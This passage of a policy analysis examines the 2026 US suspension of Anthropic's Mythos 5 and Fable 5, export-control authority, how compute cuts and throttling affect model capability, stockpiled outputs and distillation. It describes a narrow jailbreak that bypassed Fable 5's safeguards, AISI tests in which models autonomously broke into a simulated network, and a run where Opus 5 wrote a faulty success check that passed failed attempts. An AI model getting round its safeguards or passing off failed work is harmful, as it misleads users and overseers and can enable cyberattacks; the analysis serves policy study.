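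This concern had some basis. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same model with safeguards, so a broad enough jailbreak (a way around those safeguards) could in principle give the public much of the capability Anthropic had reserved for its partners. Officials also thought Anthropic had been too relaxed. One source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company dismissed the problem as isolated when it should have fixed it or paused access. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), officials accuse the company of failing to honour a recent executive order on cybersecurity.

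Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the bypass was narrow and essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. No tester had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. The company argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no frontier developer could release anything new. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted this done through a transparent process set out in law. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government several times about the planned release and that officials had not objected.

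Anthropic then tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could all identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Every model Anthropic tested could also reproduce the one exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much weaker model. Kimi K2.7 matters most for judging the cutoff, because no order to Anthropic affects downloaded copies of it. On this evidence, the withdrawal didn't stop anyone from doing what Amazon's researchers had done.

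Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but people outside the company gave it some support. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, said the researchers had asked the kind of questions ordinary defenders ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter backing the company.

But the test covered only the flaws in one report. It did not show that Kimi K2.7 could match Mythos 5 with the safeguards off, and Anthropic didn't claim that it could. The section on how long a cutoff would hold covers how far open-weight models lag behind. Anthropic was measuring what this bypass had unlocked, while officials were worried about what the next one might unlock, so both could be right. The order prevented the public from finding a worse technique for nearly three weeks, though it did almost nothing about the reported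 one.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice to one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The process is quick. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that such letters need no formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, and that this one had no interagency review. He said the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call".

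Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions that Lutnick cited. One is a regulation on military intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, which makes it an odd basis for barring nearly all foreigners. The other is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power.

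The larger difficulty is whether a person who uses a model over the internet has received an export. Under US rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country can count as exporting it to their home country, but only if the technology is "released". Someone who types a question and reads the answer never sees the model's weights. The bureau has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and it said in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release.

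The government could reply that access allows distillation. The essay responds that the rules on foreigners inside the country already exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes recover the human-readable original from it. If handing over object code is not a release despite that possibility, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make answering questions a release.

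The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on June 23, when both models had already been offline for eleven days. The order's doubtful legal authority did not slow the cutoff, because Anthropic complied before disputing it.

### How access came back

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily after the order. On June 26 Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. He also exempted Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Reddie (2026). Anthropic could now check whether a customer was on the list instead of establishing anyone's nationality, which was easy because Mythos 5 had few customers. Selective access was therefore possible, but it took two weeks to arrange and worked by readmitting known organisations.

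Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on June 30. His post, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, cited a new evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, and Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) confirmed that it was working on Amazon's cloud that day. Mythos 5 remained limited to a set of US organisations while Anthropic and the government discussed its other partners.

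In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases and passes the blocked requests to Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised the government early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, quick warning of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Anthropic reported no change to the underlying model. Since it still had the weights and the chips, it could restore Fable 5 within a day of getting permission.

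## How much capability a cut in compute removes

The June withdrawal removed both models completely. Several of the controls described earlier, such as customer quotas and partial chip licences, would instead leave users with a fraction of their usual compute. How much capability they lose then depends largely on whether they do fewer tasks to the same standard, the same number of tasks less well, or something in between.

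### Fewer tasks, or worse results on each

Suppose an operator has total compute C for the day and uses an inference budget of c on each task. The number of tasks, n, is

n = C / c

If C falls by 99% and c stays the same, n also falls by 99%. Ord uses this division to show how inference scaling would reduce the initial impact of a powerful new model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has estimated that the chips used to train a frontier model can afterwards run "millions" of copies of it. If the new model needs a hundred times more compute per task, the developer can run only a hundredth as many copies. Running the original number of copies a hundred times more slowly would complete the same amount of work per day.

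The operator could instead keep every task and reduce c. The cost of doing so depends on how performance varies with the budget. On many tests a model's average score rises by roughly the same number of points each time the budget grows tenfold, until it levels off:

S(c) = min(S_max, a + b log₁₀ c)

Here S(c) is the average score at budget c, b is the number of points gained per tenfold increase in c, and a sets the height of the curve. S_max is the plateau, the score at which more compute stops helping.

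For example, an operator might attempt 10,000 tasks a day and succeed on 60% of them, with budgets just large enough to reach the plateau. A 99% cut divides the compute by 100, or two factors of ten. If the operator spreads the remaining compute evenly across all the tasks, success falls by 24 points when b = 12, to 36%. If the operator instead gives 100 tasks their full budget and drops the rest, success on those 100 stays at 60%.

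Spreading the remaining compute still produces 3,600 successes a day, so a 99% cut in compute removes only 40% of the successes. An operator whose budgets were ten times what the plateau required would lose even less, because the first tenfold cut would not reduce its successes.

### Hard tasks that need many attempts

The arithmetic is different when a model rarely succeeds but someone can reliably check each result. Examples include finding an attack program that works, or a proof that a computer can verify. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

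1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success (p = 1%), cutting compute by 99%, from 300 attempts to three, lowers the chance of at least one success from about 95% to about 3%. The table applies the same cut to both kinds of work, starting from 10,000 tasks a day.

| Use of compute | Tasks attempted | Score rises with log of budget: success rate | Successes | 1% chance per attempt: success rate | Successes |
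|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 10,000 | 60% | 6,000 | 95% (300 attempts each) | about 9,500 |
| After, spread evenly | 10,000 | 36% | 3,600 | 3% (3 attempts each) | about 300 |
| After, concentrated | 100 | 60% | 60 | 95% (300 attempts each) | about 95 |

If the operator spreads the remaining compute across all 10,000 tasks, it almost never succeeds on the hard ones. It can restore success on the 100 most important tasks by giving them the attempts it would have made on the other 9,900, because the cut reduces the number of attempts but not the quality of each one.

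An attacker who would accept any victim doesn't need to concentrate attempts on one company. Three hundred attempts with a 1% chance each have a 95% chance of producing at least one success, whether they all target one company or are spread across 300 similar ones. An operator who can wait can also make as many attempts as before the cut by taking 100 days instead of one.

All of this depends on having a way to check the answers. Without one, 300 attempts leave the user with about three right answers among 297 wrong ones. Picking the most common answer helps only if the right one comes up more often than any particular wrong one. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) notes that the benefit of this voting levels off as the number of samples grows. The formula also assumes that failures are independent. If the model lacks an idea that the task requires, all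 300 attempts may fail for the same reason.

### What happens to real models

Early results for o1 and early estimates of how inference compute can substitute for training compute established the general pattern. OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model at the time. But this evidence comes from old models and mostly from short problems.

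In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues measured the curves for 12 models released between April 2025 and April 2026. Most of the team work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. They gave six of the models five general tests, with five attempts at each task under each of two conditions. The model could keep submitting answers in both conditions, but it learned whether each answer was right in only one of them. When a model's working text grew too long, the software replaced the older parts with a summary so that the model could continue.

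The table shows how much the average score rose when the budget increased from the largest that published tests typically use to the largest that McFadyen and colleagues tried. The last column converts each gain into b, the number of points gained per tenfold increase in budget.

| Test | Increase in tokens per attempt | Average gain | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 points | 12 |
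| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 points | 6 |
| TerminalBench (tasks done by typing computer commands) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 points | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 points | 1 |
| HealthBench (hard medical conversations) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 points | 0.1 |

The value of 12 in the worked example is therefore realistic for difficult mathematics but far too high for medical advice. The value is also imprecise, because the FrontierMath test used only 12 problems and the gain varied by about 11 points either way. The TerminalBench figure comes from a small increase in budget, so it could easily be wrong over a larger range.

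Cutting compute moves a model back down these curves. Reducing the budget on Humanity's Last Exam by 99%, from five million tokens to 50,000, would lower scores by about 12 points. The same percentage cut on HealthBench, from ten million tokens to 100,000, would barely change scores, because all six models had levelled off within 16,000. The SWE-Bench Pro curve is also flat at the top, but a cut that deep would go below the flat part. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising budgets from one million to ten million tokens improved performance on the two software tests by about 25%, and a deep cut would lose that gain.

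Feedback made the most difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where repeated submissions raised success by 25 points when models knew whether they were right and by nine when they didn't. On FrontierMath the difference was small and could have been chance. A reliable check therefore helps much more on some tasks than on others. McFadyen and colleagues also found that splitting a budget among several shorter attempts worked best on question-and-answer tests and worst where the model had to build up work in a computer system. The formula for repeated attempts fits question-and-answer tests better than a long network intrusion, which may need one large budget.

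### Long tasks and minimum budgets

Extra compute has helped most consistently in cybersecurity. For AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and the security company Irregular ran models released up to November 2025 with much larger token budgets than usual. Each doubling of the tokens raised the success rate by about the same amount, as the formula predicts. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from ten million to 50 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues later tested ten models on this kind of exercise, and all ten were still improving at 50 million tokens.

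On a single task, a model usually needs some minimum number of tokens to finish, and extra tokens below that minimum may bring it closer without producing anything usable. Across 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks, AISI found that the fewest tokens any model needed rose nearly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task took thousands of tokens, an hour-long task took millions, and a week-long task took billions. The curve for a whole test is smooth because it combines many tasks with different minimums, so each increase in the token budget brings a few more within reach.

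Cutting the token budget for each task works rather like limiting the length of the tasks a model can complete. AISI measures this with an 80% time horizon, which is how long a task would take a human if the model succeeds at it 80% of the time. For the leading models it tested, the horizon on cyber tasks was about 14 hours with 50 million tokens and about two hours with 2.5 million. A 95% cut in the budget would therefore remove the ability to complete most long tasks. With less than 30 million tokens, no model AISI tested completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours.

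Newer models generally lose more capability from a cut in compute because they make better use of large budgets. They also need fewer tokens for some tasks that models could already do. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models solved harder tasks on all six tests they compared, but used significantly fewer tokens on only four.

Other results suggest that operators often use more compute than they need, so a modest cut to a wasteful system might not reduce its capability and might even improve it. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* cites a study of AI agents in which a higher reasoning setting gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 combinations of model, agent software and test. It cites another in which general-purpose agents gained little from longer or repeated runs. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, the runs that used the most tokens usually didn't get the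 highest scores.

These findings are compatible with AISI's, because AISI's gains come mainly from tasks where a model can test its own work by running a program or trying an attack. But those tasks include the ones that worry governments most, so the finding that extra compute is often wasted in general is weak evidence that a hacker would waste it.

### The Zero Energy test

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The network, Zero Energy, imitates the systems of an invented company doing sensitive commercial research. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, it has no weak route deliberately left for models to find.

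Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The best run took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

Suppose a customer spends $1 million a day on the model, enough for nearly 6,000 runs at the median price, and then loses 99% of that budget. The remaining $10,000 still pays for about 59 runs a day. The cut would have to exceed 99.98% before the customer could no longer afford one run a day, and even then the customer could save up for a run over several days.

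Fifty-nine runs would not mean 59 successful attacks on real companies, because AISI switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use and nobody was defending the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, as if an attacker had already got a foothold. Zero Energy is smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real users, so the models had less to search but also fewer ways in. The models had no internet access, and AISI regards the result as a minimum for what they can do.

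The conclusion about throttling holds even with a large allowance for these conditions. If a real, defended network took ten times as much compute and only one run in ten succeeded, each success would cost about $16,800. A customer able to spend $10,000 a day could then expect a success roughly every two days.

A run that costs about $11 an hour is unlikely to need a large cluster, which seems to weaken Barnett's concession that inspectors might restrain dangerous inference if it required very large amounts of compute. This matters most when someone holds the weights of a model this capable, because OpenAI can close the account of a customer it catches running dangerous inference.

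A limit on each run would work better than a limit on total spending. At least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs cost $168 or more, so a provider that stopped every run at $100 would have stopped at least half of them before they succeeded. To enforce such a limit, the provider would have to work out which requests belonged to the same run. This is difficult because an agent sends a long series of separate requests and can save its notes and resume under another account.

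Slowing the chips also makes each run take longer, which a smaller budget doesn't do. If every chip the attacker could use ran at 1% of its normal speed, as unlicensed chips would in the RAND design described earlier, a 15-hour run would take about two months. In that time, the company might well notice the intruder or fix the flaw. Adding chips would help less than it does with independent attempts, because each step of an intrusion depends on the result of the last.

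### Which dangers throttling reduces

Throttling is most effective against harm that comes from volume. A criminal who uses a model to write millions of fraudulent messages already uses very little compute on each one and can't shorten a 500-token message to five tokens, so a 99% cut in compute stops close to 99% of the messages. The same goes for a government that uses a model to read its citizens' email. A campaign against thousands of companies at once would shrink to a few dozen companies, and defenders could respond to each attack with more care.

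A cut removes less capability when the operator has been giving each task a generous amount of compute. In the first worked example, the operator kept 60% of its successes (3,600 of 6,000) after a 99% cut because it could reduce the compute used on every task. Someone searching a large body of software for easy flaws may be in that position, and would still find many of them with much less compute.

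Throttling would restrict large research programmes without stopping them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a price of about $85 per 100 million tokens for Claude Opus 4.6, so a task that needs a billion tokens costs about $850. A laboratory limited to $10,000 a day could still do 11 of these tasks daily, but it couldn't keep thousands of copies of the model working on different ideas. If the danger is that AI systems speed up a whole field of research, throttling would slow that research considerably, at least until prices for the same capability fall further.

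Throttling does little to reduce a danger that comes from a few valuable tasks, such as breaking into one particular network or answering one question about a weapon, because the operator can concentrate the remaining compute on them. An operator who ran a million equal tasks a day and then lost 99% of the compute could still give one task 10,000 times its old budget. Ord thinks the earliest threat from inference scaling may come from someone multiplying the compute for a small number of important tasks by as much as 100,000. The plateau limits the gain from this extra compute, but distillation can move some of that gain into the weights, where a later cut in compute won't remove it.

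A government therefore has to set the size of a cut by the task it fears that needs the least compute. Halving a criminal's compute roughly halves the harm from mass fraud. But for a single intrusion at Zero Energy's price, even a 99% cut leaves a user dozens of tries a day, so the government would need to cut off that user entirely.

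## Stored outputs that remain useful after the model stops

Serving is a flow that a cutoff can stop, but its results accumulate and stay with the user. If a model produces r useful results a day and each stays useful for L days on average, the user's stock eventually settles at about

stock ≈ r × L

If a model produces ten results a day and each stays useful for two days, the user has a stock of about 20 useful results. If each stays useful for a year, the stock is about 3,650. A cutoff stops new results, but the stock shrinks only as existing results go out of date, so the effect depends heavily on what the user had been asking for.

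### How long outputs keep their value

| Output | How long it stays useful | What ends its usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs and scientific findings | Indefinitely | Nothing, if they are correct |
| Software and designs | Years | Changes in the conditions they rely on |
| Software vulnerabilities | Until patched | A fix, once people install it |
| Plans and live advice | Hours or days | New events |

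These durations are rough. A flaw in a phone that updates itself may last only days after the manufacturer learns of it, while a flaw in a factory controller that nobody updates could last as long as the machine. A developer that keeps records of its closed model's work could shorten the time a customer's stored flaws stay useful by reporting them to the software's makers. It couldn't do this for flaws that someone found by running the weights on their own chips.

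Stored software keeps working only while its surroundings stay much the same. In *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), language models wrote control programs for simulated robots, and the programs then ran with no model involved. Programs written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded 87.8% of the time on tasks the model had practised, and 59.7% when the scene changed or the hardware developed a fault. The worst fault was a moved camera, which cut success on one set of tasks to 9%. The programs assumed a fixed camera position, and the model was no longer running to detect the error. A human programmer could probably have fixed that in an afternoon, so a user with good engineers can keep stored software working for much longer.

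### Long searches with short results

Some results take far more work to find than to use. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which send each point in space to another point. The Jacobian determinant describes how such a map stretches space around each point. If the determinant is a nonzero constant, nearby points never land on the same spot. The conjecture was that distant points never do either, and that the map can always be reversed.

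The counterexample fits on three lines. With u = 1 + xy, it sends the point (x, y, z) to the point with these coordinates:

u³z + y²u(4 + 3xy)

y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

Its determinant is −2 everywhere, but it can't be reversed because it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0).

Anyone who knows some calculus can check the counterexample by hand. Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), calls this "an extremely quick verification" but thinks brute force would have been very unlikely to find the map. About 1,300 terms of the determinant have to cancel, and each of the three polynomials has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, checked the map by computer in a proof dated July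 20, the day Levent Alpöge announced the map. If Anthropic had withdrawn Fable again the next day, mathematicians would still have had the whole result.

An attack program can be just as easy to reuse. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. Claude Mythos Preview took about 60 hours to do the research, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. The finished attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of HAWK. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a cryptographer's commentary, points out that anyone with the code can check that it recovers keys. The attack put nobody at risk because no working system relied on HAWK.

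Mythos Preview also sped up an attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. That result is much harder to check, because even with a formal proof, experts have to confirm that it proves the right statement. A user who can't check a stored result without the model may not be able to rely on it after a cutoff.

### Weaknesses in the internet's cryptography

The findings that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in December 2026 are more dangerous. In a joint statement, the companies said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the new US standards for post-quantum cryptography.

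Switching off the models would not have erased these findings, so the companies had to protect both. They restricted access to the findings and withheld the researchers' methods and the exact dates of discovery. They also tightened security around their most capable models and are adding safeguards to stop models from helping to develop new attacks.

These weaknesses stay useful to an attacker until the people who rely on the old cryptography replace it. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to take several years to replace it in their own systems and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027, with critical systems done sooner. Even these two companies, which are rich and know what the problem is, will be exposed for months, and most organisations will probably take longer. If the weaknesses affect encryption, replacing it won't protect messages that someone has already intercepted and saved.

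### How much of a crisis a stockpile covers

Suppose a user has stored results for a share q of the tasks that a crisis brings. The user succeeds at a rate of s₁ with full compute and s₀ without it. If stored results work as well as new ones, then after a cutoff

remaining success = q × s₁ + (1 − q) × s₀

With 30% coverage, 80% success with full compute and 20% without, this gives

0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 20% = 38%

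Without the stockpile, the cutoff would have reduced success from 80% to 20%, a loss of 60 points. The stockpile prevents 18 points of that loss, or 30%. Under these assumptions, the share of the loss that a stockpile prevents always equals the share of tasks it covers. If old results now work only half the time, they prevent less of the loss, and success after the cutoff is 29%.

Even 30% coverage seems hard to achieve when questions vary. In *Accelerating LLM Inference with Precomputed Query Storage*, Park, Cho and colleagues (2025) had a model write 150,000 likely questions about a set of documents, along with the answers. With strict matching, the store covered 22.5%, 11% and 8% of the questions from three standard datasets about those documents. In the example above, those figures would leave success at about 34%, 27% and 25%. Looser matching raised coverage on the best dataset to 93%,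 but the answers' word overlap with the correct ones fell by about a third.

*KGCache* (2026) tested a system that saved the background facts it had looked up for earlier questions instead of predicting new ones. No question repeated exactly, and the system could reuse saved material for at most 8.2% of questions. Both tests used ordinary factual questions. Park and colleagues also knew in advance which documents the questions would be about, and a crisis would probably be less predictable.

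Attackers can do much better because they choose their own tasks. The ministry in the earlier example can pick targets that have the flaws it has listed in other countries' software, so its coverage is close to 100% until somebody patches those flaws. Defenders can't choose which attacks they face, so a cutoff that applies to everyone may hurt them more than it hurts a prepared attacker.

### Unforeseen and interactive tasks

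Advice for a changing situation is hard to store because the possibilities multiply. If each step of an operation can turn out in ten ways, six steps can unfold in a million ways, and the right response may differ in each. Nobody can prepare a separate plan for each one. A program can cover many cases with one rule, such as "look for the object again before each move", but its author still has to foresee what kinds of things might go wrong.

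Wang and colleagues measured how much performance is lost without live access by having two models control a physical robot, first through programs written in advance and then live. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4% with its finished programs and 88.0% live, when it could look at new camera images and correct its mistakes. Cutting it off after it had written the programs would have reduced its score by more than half. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 70.2% with finished programs and 66.4% live. A cutoff would have made little difference to it because even when live it sent 99% of its commands through scripts it had written. These figures come from one practice run per model and only five live trials per task, but chance would not easily explain a gap as large as Astra's.

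The June withdrawal interrupted this kind of interactive work. The blogger theahura (2026) wrote in *Tech Things* that their agent was improving a small shooting game when it reported that the model no longer existed.

### Preparing answers in advance

A user who expects a cut in compute can have the model do some of the reasoning beforehand. In *Sleep-time Compute*, Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025) split mathematics problems into background and a question. They gave a model the background first and had it write down any inferences that might be useful later. When the question arrived, the model needed only about a fifth of the usual compute to reach the same accuracy. When ten questions shared the same background, the average weighted compute per question fell by a factor of 2.5, with compute at question time weighted ten times as heavily as compute used in advance.

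On problems like these, a user who had prepared could lose 80% of their compute and do about as well as before. But the notes need a model to read them, so preparation helps more against throttling than against a complete cutoff. Preparation worked best when the question was easy to guess from the background. With large compute budgets, the models often did slightly better without the notes, perhaps because the notes contained distractions. When Lin and colleagues tried the method on changes to real software, it saved at most about a third of the compute.

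Later researchers have tried to predict the questions too. Hu, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipate and Learn*, built an assistant that uses idle time to predict and research what its user will need next. It finished tasks in 14.8% fewer conversational turns than an assistant that waited for requests. The gain is modest given that all 200 test scenarios contain needs that follow predictably from earlier ones.

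### Saved memories and tools

Agents also save their working methods. A "skill" is a folder of instructions and code that an agent opens when a task calls for it, and many agents keep written memories of what worked. These are ordinary files, so after a cutoff a user can give them to a different model. (Stored outputs can also serve as training data, which the next two sections cover.)

In the best cases, very little capability is lost when the model stops. *SKILL-DISCO* (2026) gave Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, skills made with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The small model completed 98.5% of a set of simulated household tasks, compared with 96.3% for GPT-4o using the same skills. On the hardest robot tasks that Wang and colleagues tried, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 46.9% with no saved material and 60.6% with a library written by the stronger Opus 5.

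Other results are less encouraging. Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Transfer*, gave weak models skills that worked well for strong ones. In six of eight set-ups the weak models did worse than with no skill at all, because the instructions left out steps that a strong model takes without being told. Lan and colleagues then compared the two models' work step by step and rewrote the skills to include what was missing. The results for GPT-4.1 mini, with GPT-5.4 as the strong model, varied widely by task:

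| Task | Weak model, no skill | Weak model, original skill | Weak model, rewritten skill | Strong model, original skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing spreadsheets | 15.5% | 25.5% | 48.5% | 67.5% |
| Questions about old US Treasury documents | 17.1% | 8.6% | 18.6% | 57.1% |

The rewritten skill closed 63% of the gap between the unaided weak model and the strong one on spreadsheets, but only 4% on the Treasury documents. Lan and colleagues think the results differ because written steps can fix a faulty procedure but can't easily supply an ability the weak model lacks. The method also needs examples of the strong model doing the work, so a user would have to record them before the cutoff.

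A saved library can also contain mistakes. *WikiSkill* (2026) found that workarounds written for one model can make another perform worse. In one of Wang and colleagues' runs, Opus 5 wrote a faulty test for whether the robot had succeeded, and 91% of the 699 attempts the test later approved had actually failed. Every later session inherited the test. That run scored 4.6% overall, while two others with the same set-up scored 15.5% and 23.6%. Opus 5 never caught the error, and a weaker model that took over the library would probably be no better at finding it.

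### Would a warning lead to stockpiling?

Purchases of AI chips before US export controls are the closest documented comparison. In October 2023 the US government announced new limits on sales to China, due to take effect 30 days later. Nvidia tried to deliver some of its 2024 orders before then, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2023). But on October 24 the company disclosed that the government had put the limits into effect immediately.

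Chinese buyers prepared earlier for the next restrictions. KrASIA's *ByteDance, Alibaba, and Tencent stockpile billions worth of Nvidia chips* reports that the three companies began planning in 2024 for possible limits on the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. They asked for about a million H20s, roughly a year's supply, ideally by the end of May 2025. The rush orders were worth more than $12 billion. Chips worth several billion dollars had shipped when the US began requiring export licences in April, and TechNode's *Chinese tech giants secured Nvidia H20 shipments worth billions* (2025) says it was unclear whether the rest arrived. Fortune (2025) attributed the surge in orders to demand for the Chinese company DeepSeek's models, so fear of controls wasn't the only motive.

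Governments now expect stockpiling. In January 2026 RTÉ, citing The Information, reported that Beijing had asked some companies to stop ordering Nvidia's H200 chips, to discourage them from buying ahead while it decided whether to allow the purchases.

AI outputs are in one way worse to stockpile than chips, because the buyer has to guess now which problems will come up later, when a chip could work on any of them. But outputs need no factory or shipping. At GPT-6.2 Astra's price in the Zero Energy test, the customer spending $1 million a day could buy nearly 180,000 runs during 30 days' notice, and more by bringing forward the rest of the year's budget.

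A sudden cutoff prevents that last-minute rush, though it also gives hospitals and other legitimate users no time to switch. It can't prevent stockpiling by users who saw it coming, as the Chinese chip buyers did. After the June withdrawal, cautious users will probably save more of what their models produce.

A provider could give notice and still limit the rush to stockpile outputs by cutting each customer's quota as soon as it announced the cutoff. If it cut quotas to a tenth of their usual size, a customer who normally used their full quota could produce only three days' worth of ordinary output during a 30-day notice period.

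## How expensive reasoning is distilled into cheaper weights

A stored output answers only the question that produced it, whereas a model distilled from such outputs (the student) can answer new questions of the same kind. What a cutoff can still remove depends on how much of the original model's ability (the teacher's) the student keeps and how much serving-time compute the student needs. (Outsiders can distil a closed model through its public interface, as the next section explains.)

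### From many attempts to one set of weights

The basic method has four steps.

1. The developer collects problems whose answers it can check, such as programs with tests.
2. It runs the teacher on each problem with a large inference budget, using long reasoning traces, many attempts or both.
3. It keeps the answers that pass the check and discards the rest.
4. It trains the student to produce the kept answers.

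On hard problems, the teacher's attempts can account for most of the cost. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the developer needs 1/p attempts on average for every answer it keeps. At a 1% success rate, 10,000 kept answers take about a million attempts. The student trains on the 10,000 successes without repeating the search that found them.

Training reduces a quantity called the loss:

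loss = −Σ log p_student(y | x)

Here x is a problem, y is an answer the teacher gave to it, and p_student(y | x) is the probability that the student would write exactly that answer. The sum runs over all the kept answers. An answer with a probability of 1% adds 4.6 to the loss, and one with a probability of 50% adds 0.7, so lowering the loss makes the teacher's answers more likely. The developer hopes that correct answers to similar problems become more likely too.

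A reasoning trace with a correct final answer can still be poor training data. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared two pipelines that differed only in whether the model writing the reasoning already knew the answer. Knowing it lowered the student model's score by 16.2 points on MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems. Most of the harm came from traces that stated the answer early instead of deriving it, which doesn't help a student solve new problems. When the model wrote its reasoning without seeing the answer, the student scored 95.1, about the same as its 95.2 before training, though the test left little room for improvement.

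Another weakness of the basic method is that the student studies only the teacher's work. Once it makes a mistake the teacher would not have made, it is in a situation its training never covered. Developers can deal with this by training on the student's own attempts, which researchers call on-policy distillation. The student writes an answer y, and the teacher gives its own probabilities for the next token at every point along the way. The loss becomes

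loss = Σ D(p_student(· | x, y so far), p_teacher(· | x, y so far))

where D measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are, and the sum runs over the tokens in the student's answer. The student gets a correction at each token, including after its own errors. The method needs the teacher's probabilities as well as its text, which is easy for a developer that holds the teacher's weights.

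### Repeated rounds and AlphaGo Zero

A developer can also use the student as the starting point for a new teacher. Here, amplification means giving a model more serving-time compute to improve its answers, and distillation means training the model to give those better answers directly. In his Forethought paper, Ord explains how DeepMind alternated the two in AlphaGo Zero, its Go program.

1. A neural network looks at the board and gives a probability for each possible move, along with the chance of winning.
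2. The network plays 25,000 games against itself, using search to choose each move.
3. Further training brings the network's immediate choices closer to those the search arrived at, and its estimates of winning closer to the actual results.
4. The improved network guides a new search, and the process repeats.

The network began with no knowledge of Go beyond the rules, so DeepMind (2017) described the program as becoming its own teacher. After 36 hours, the network with search was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol. After 72 hours, it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to none. DeepMind continued training for 40 days and 29 million games, until the network could no longer get meaningfully better at predicting the moves its own search would produce.

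At that point the program had reached the Elo ratings mentioned earlier, 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. AlphaGo Lee, which also used search, had a rating of 3,739. Elo ratings translate into expected results, where a win counts as one and a draw as half. A player rated Δ points below an opponent has an expected score of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(Δ/400))

The gap of 2,130 points implies that the network without search would win about five in a million games against the same network with search. Against AlphaGo Lee, it would win about 2% of games.

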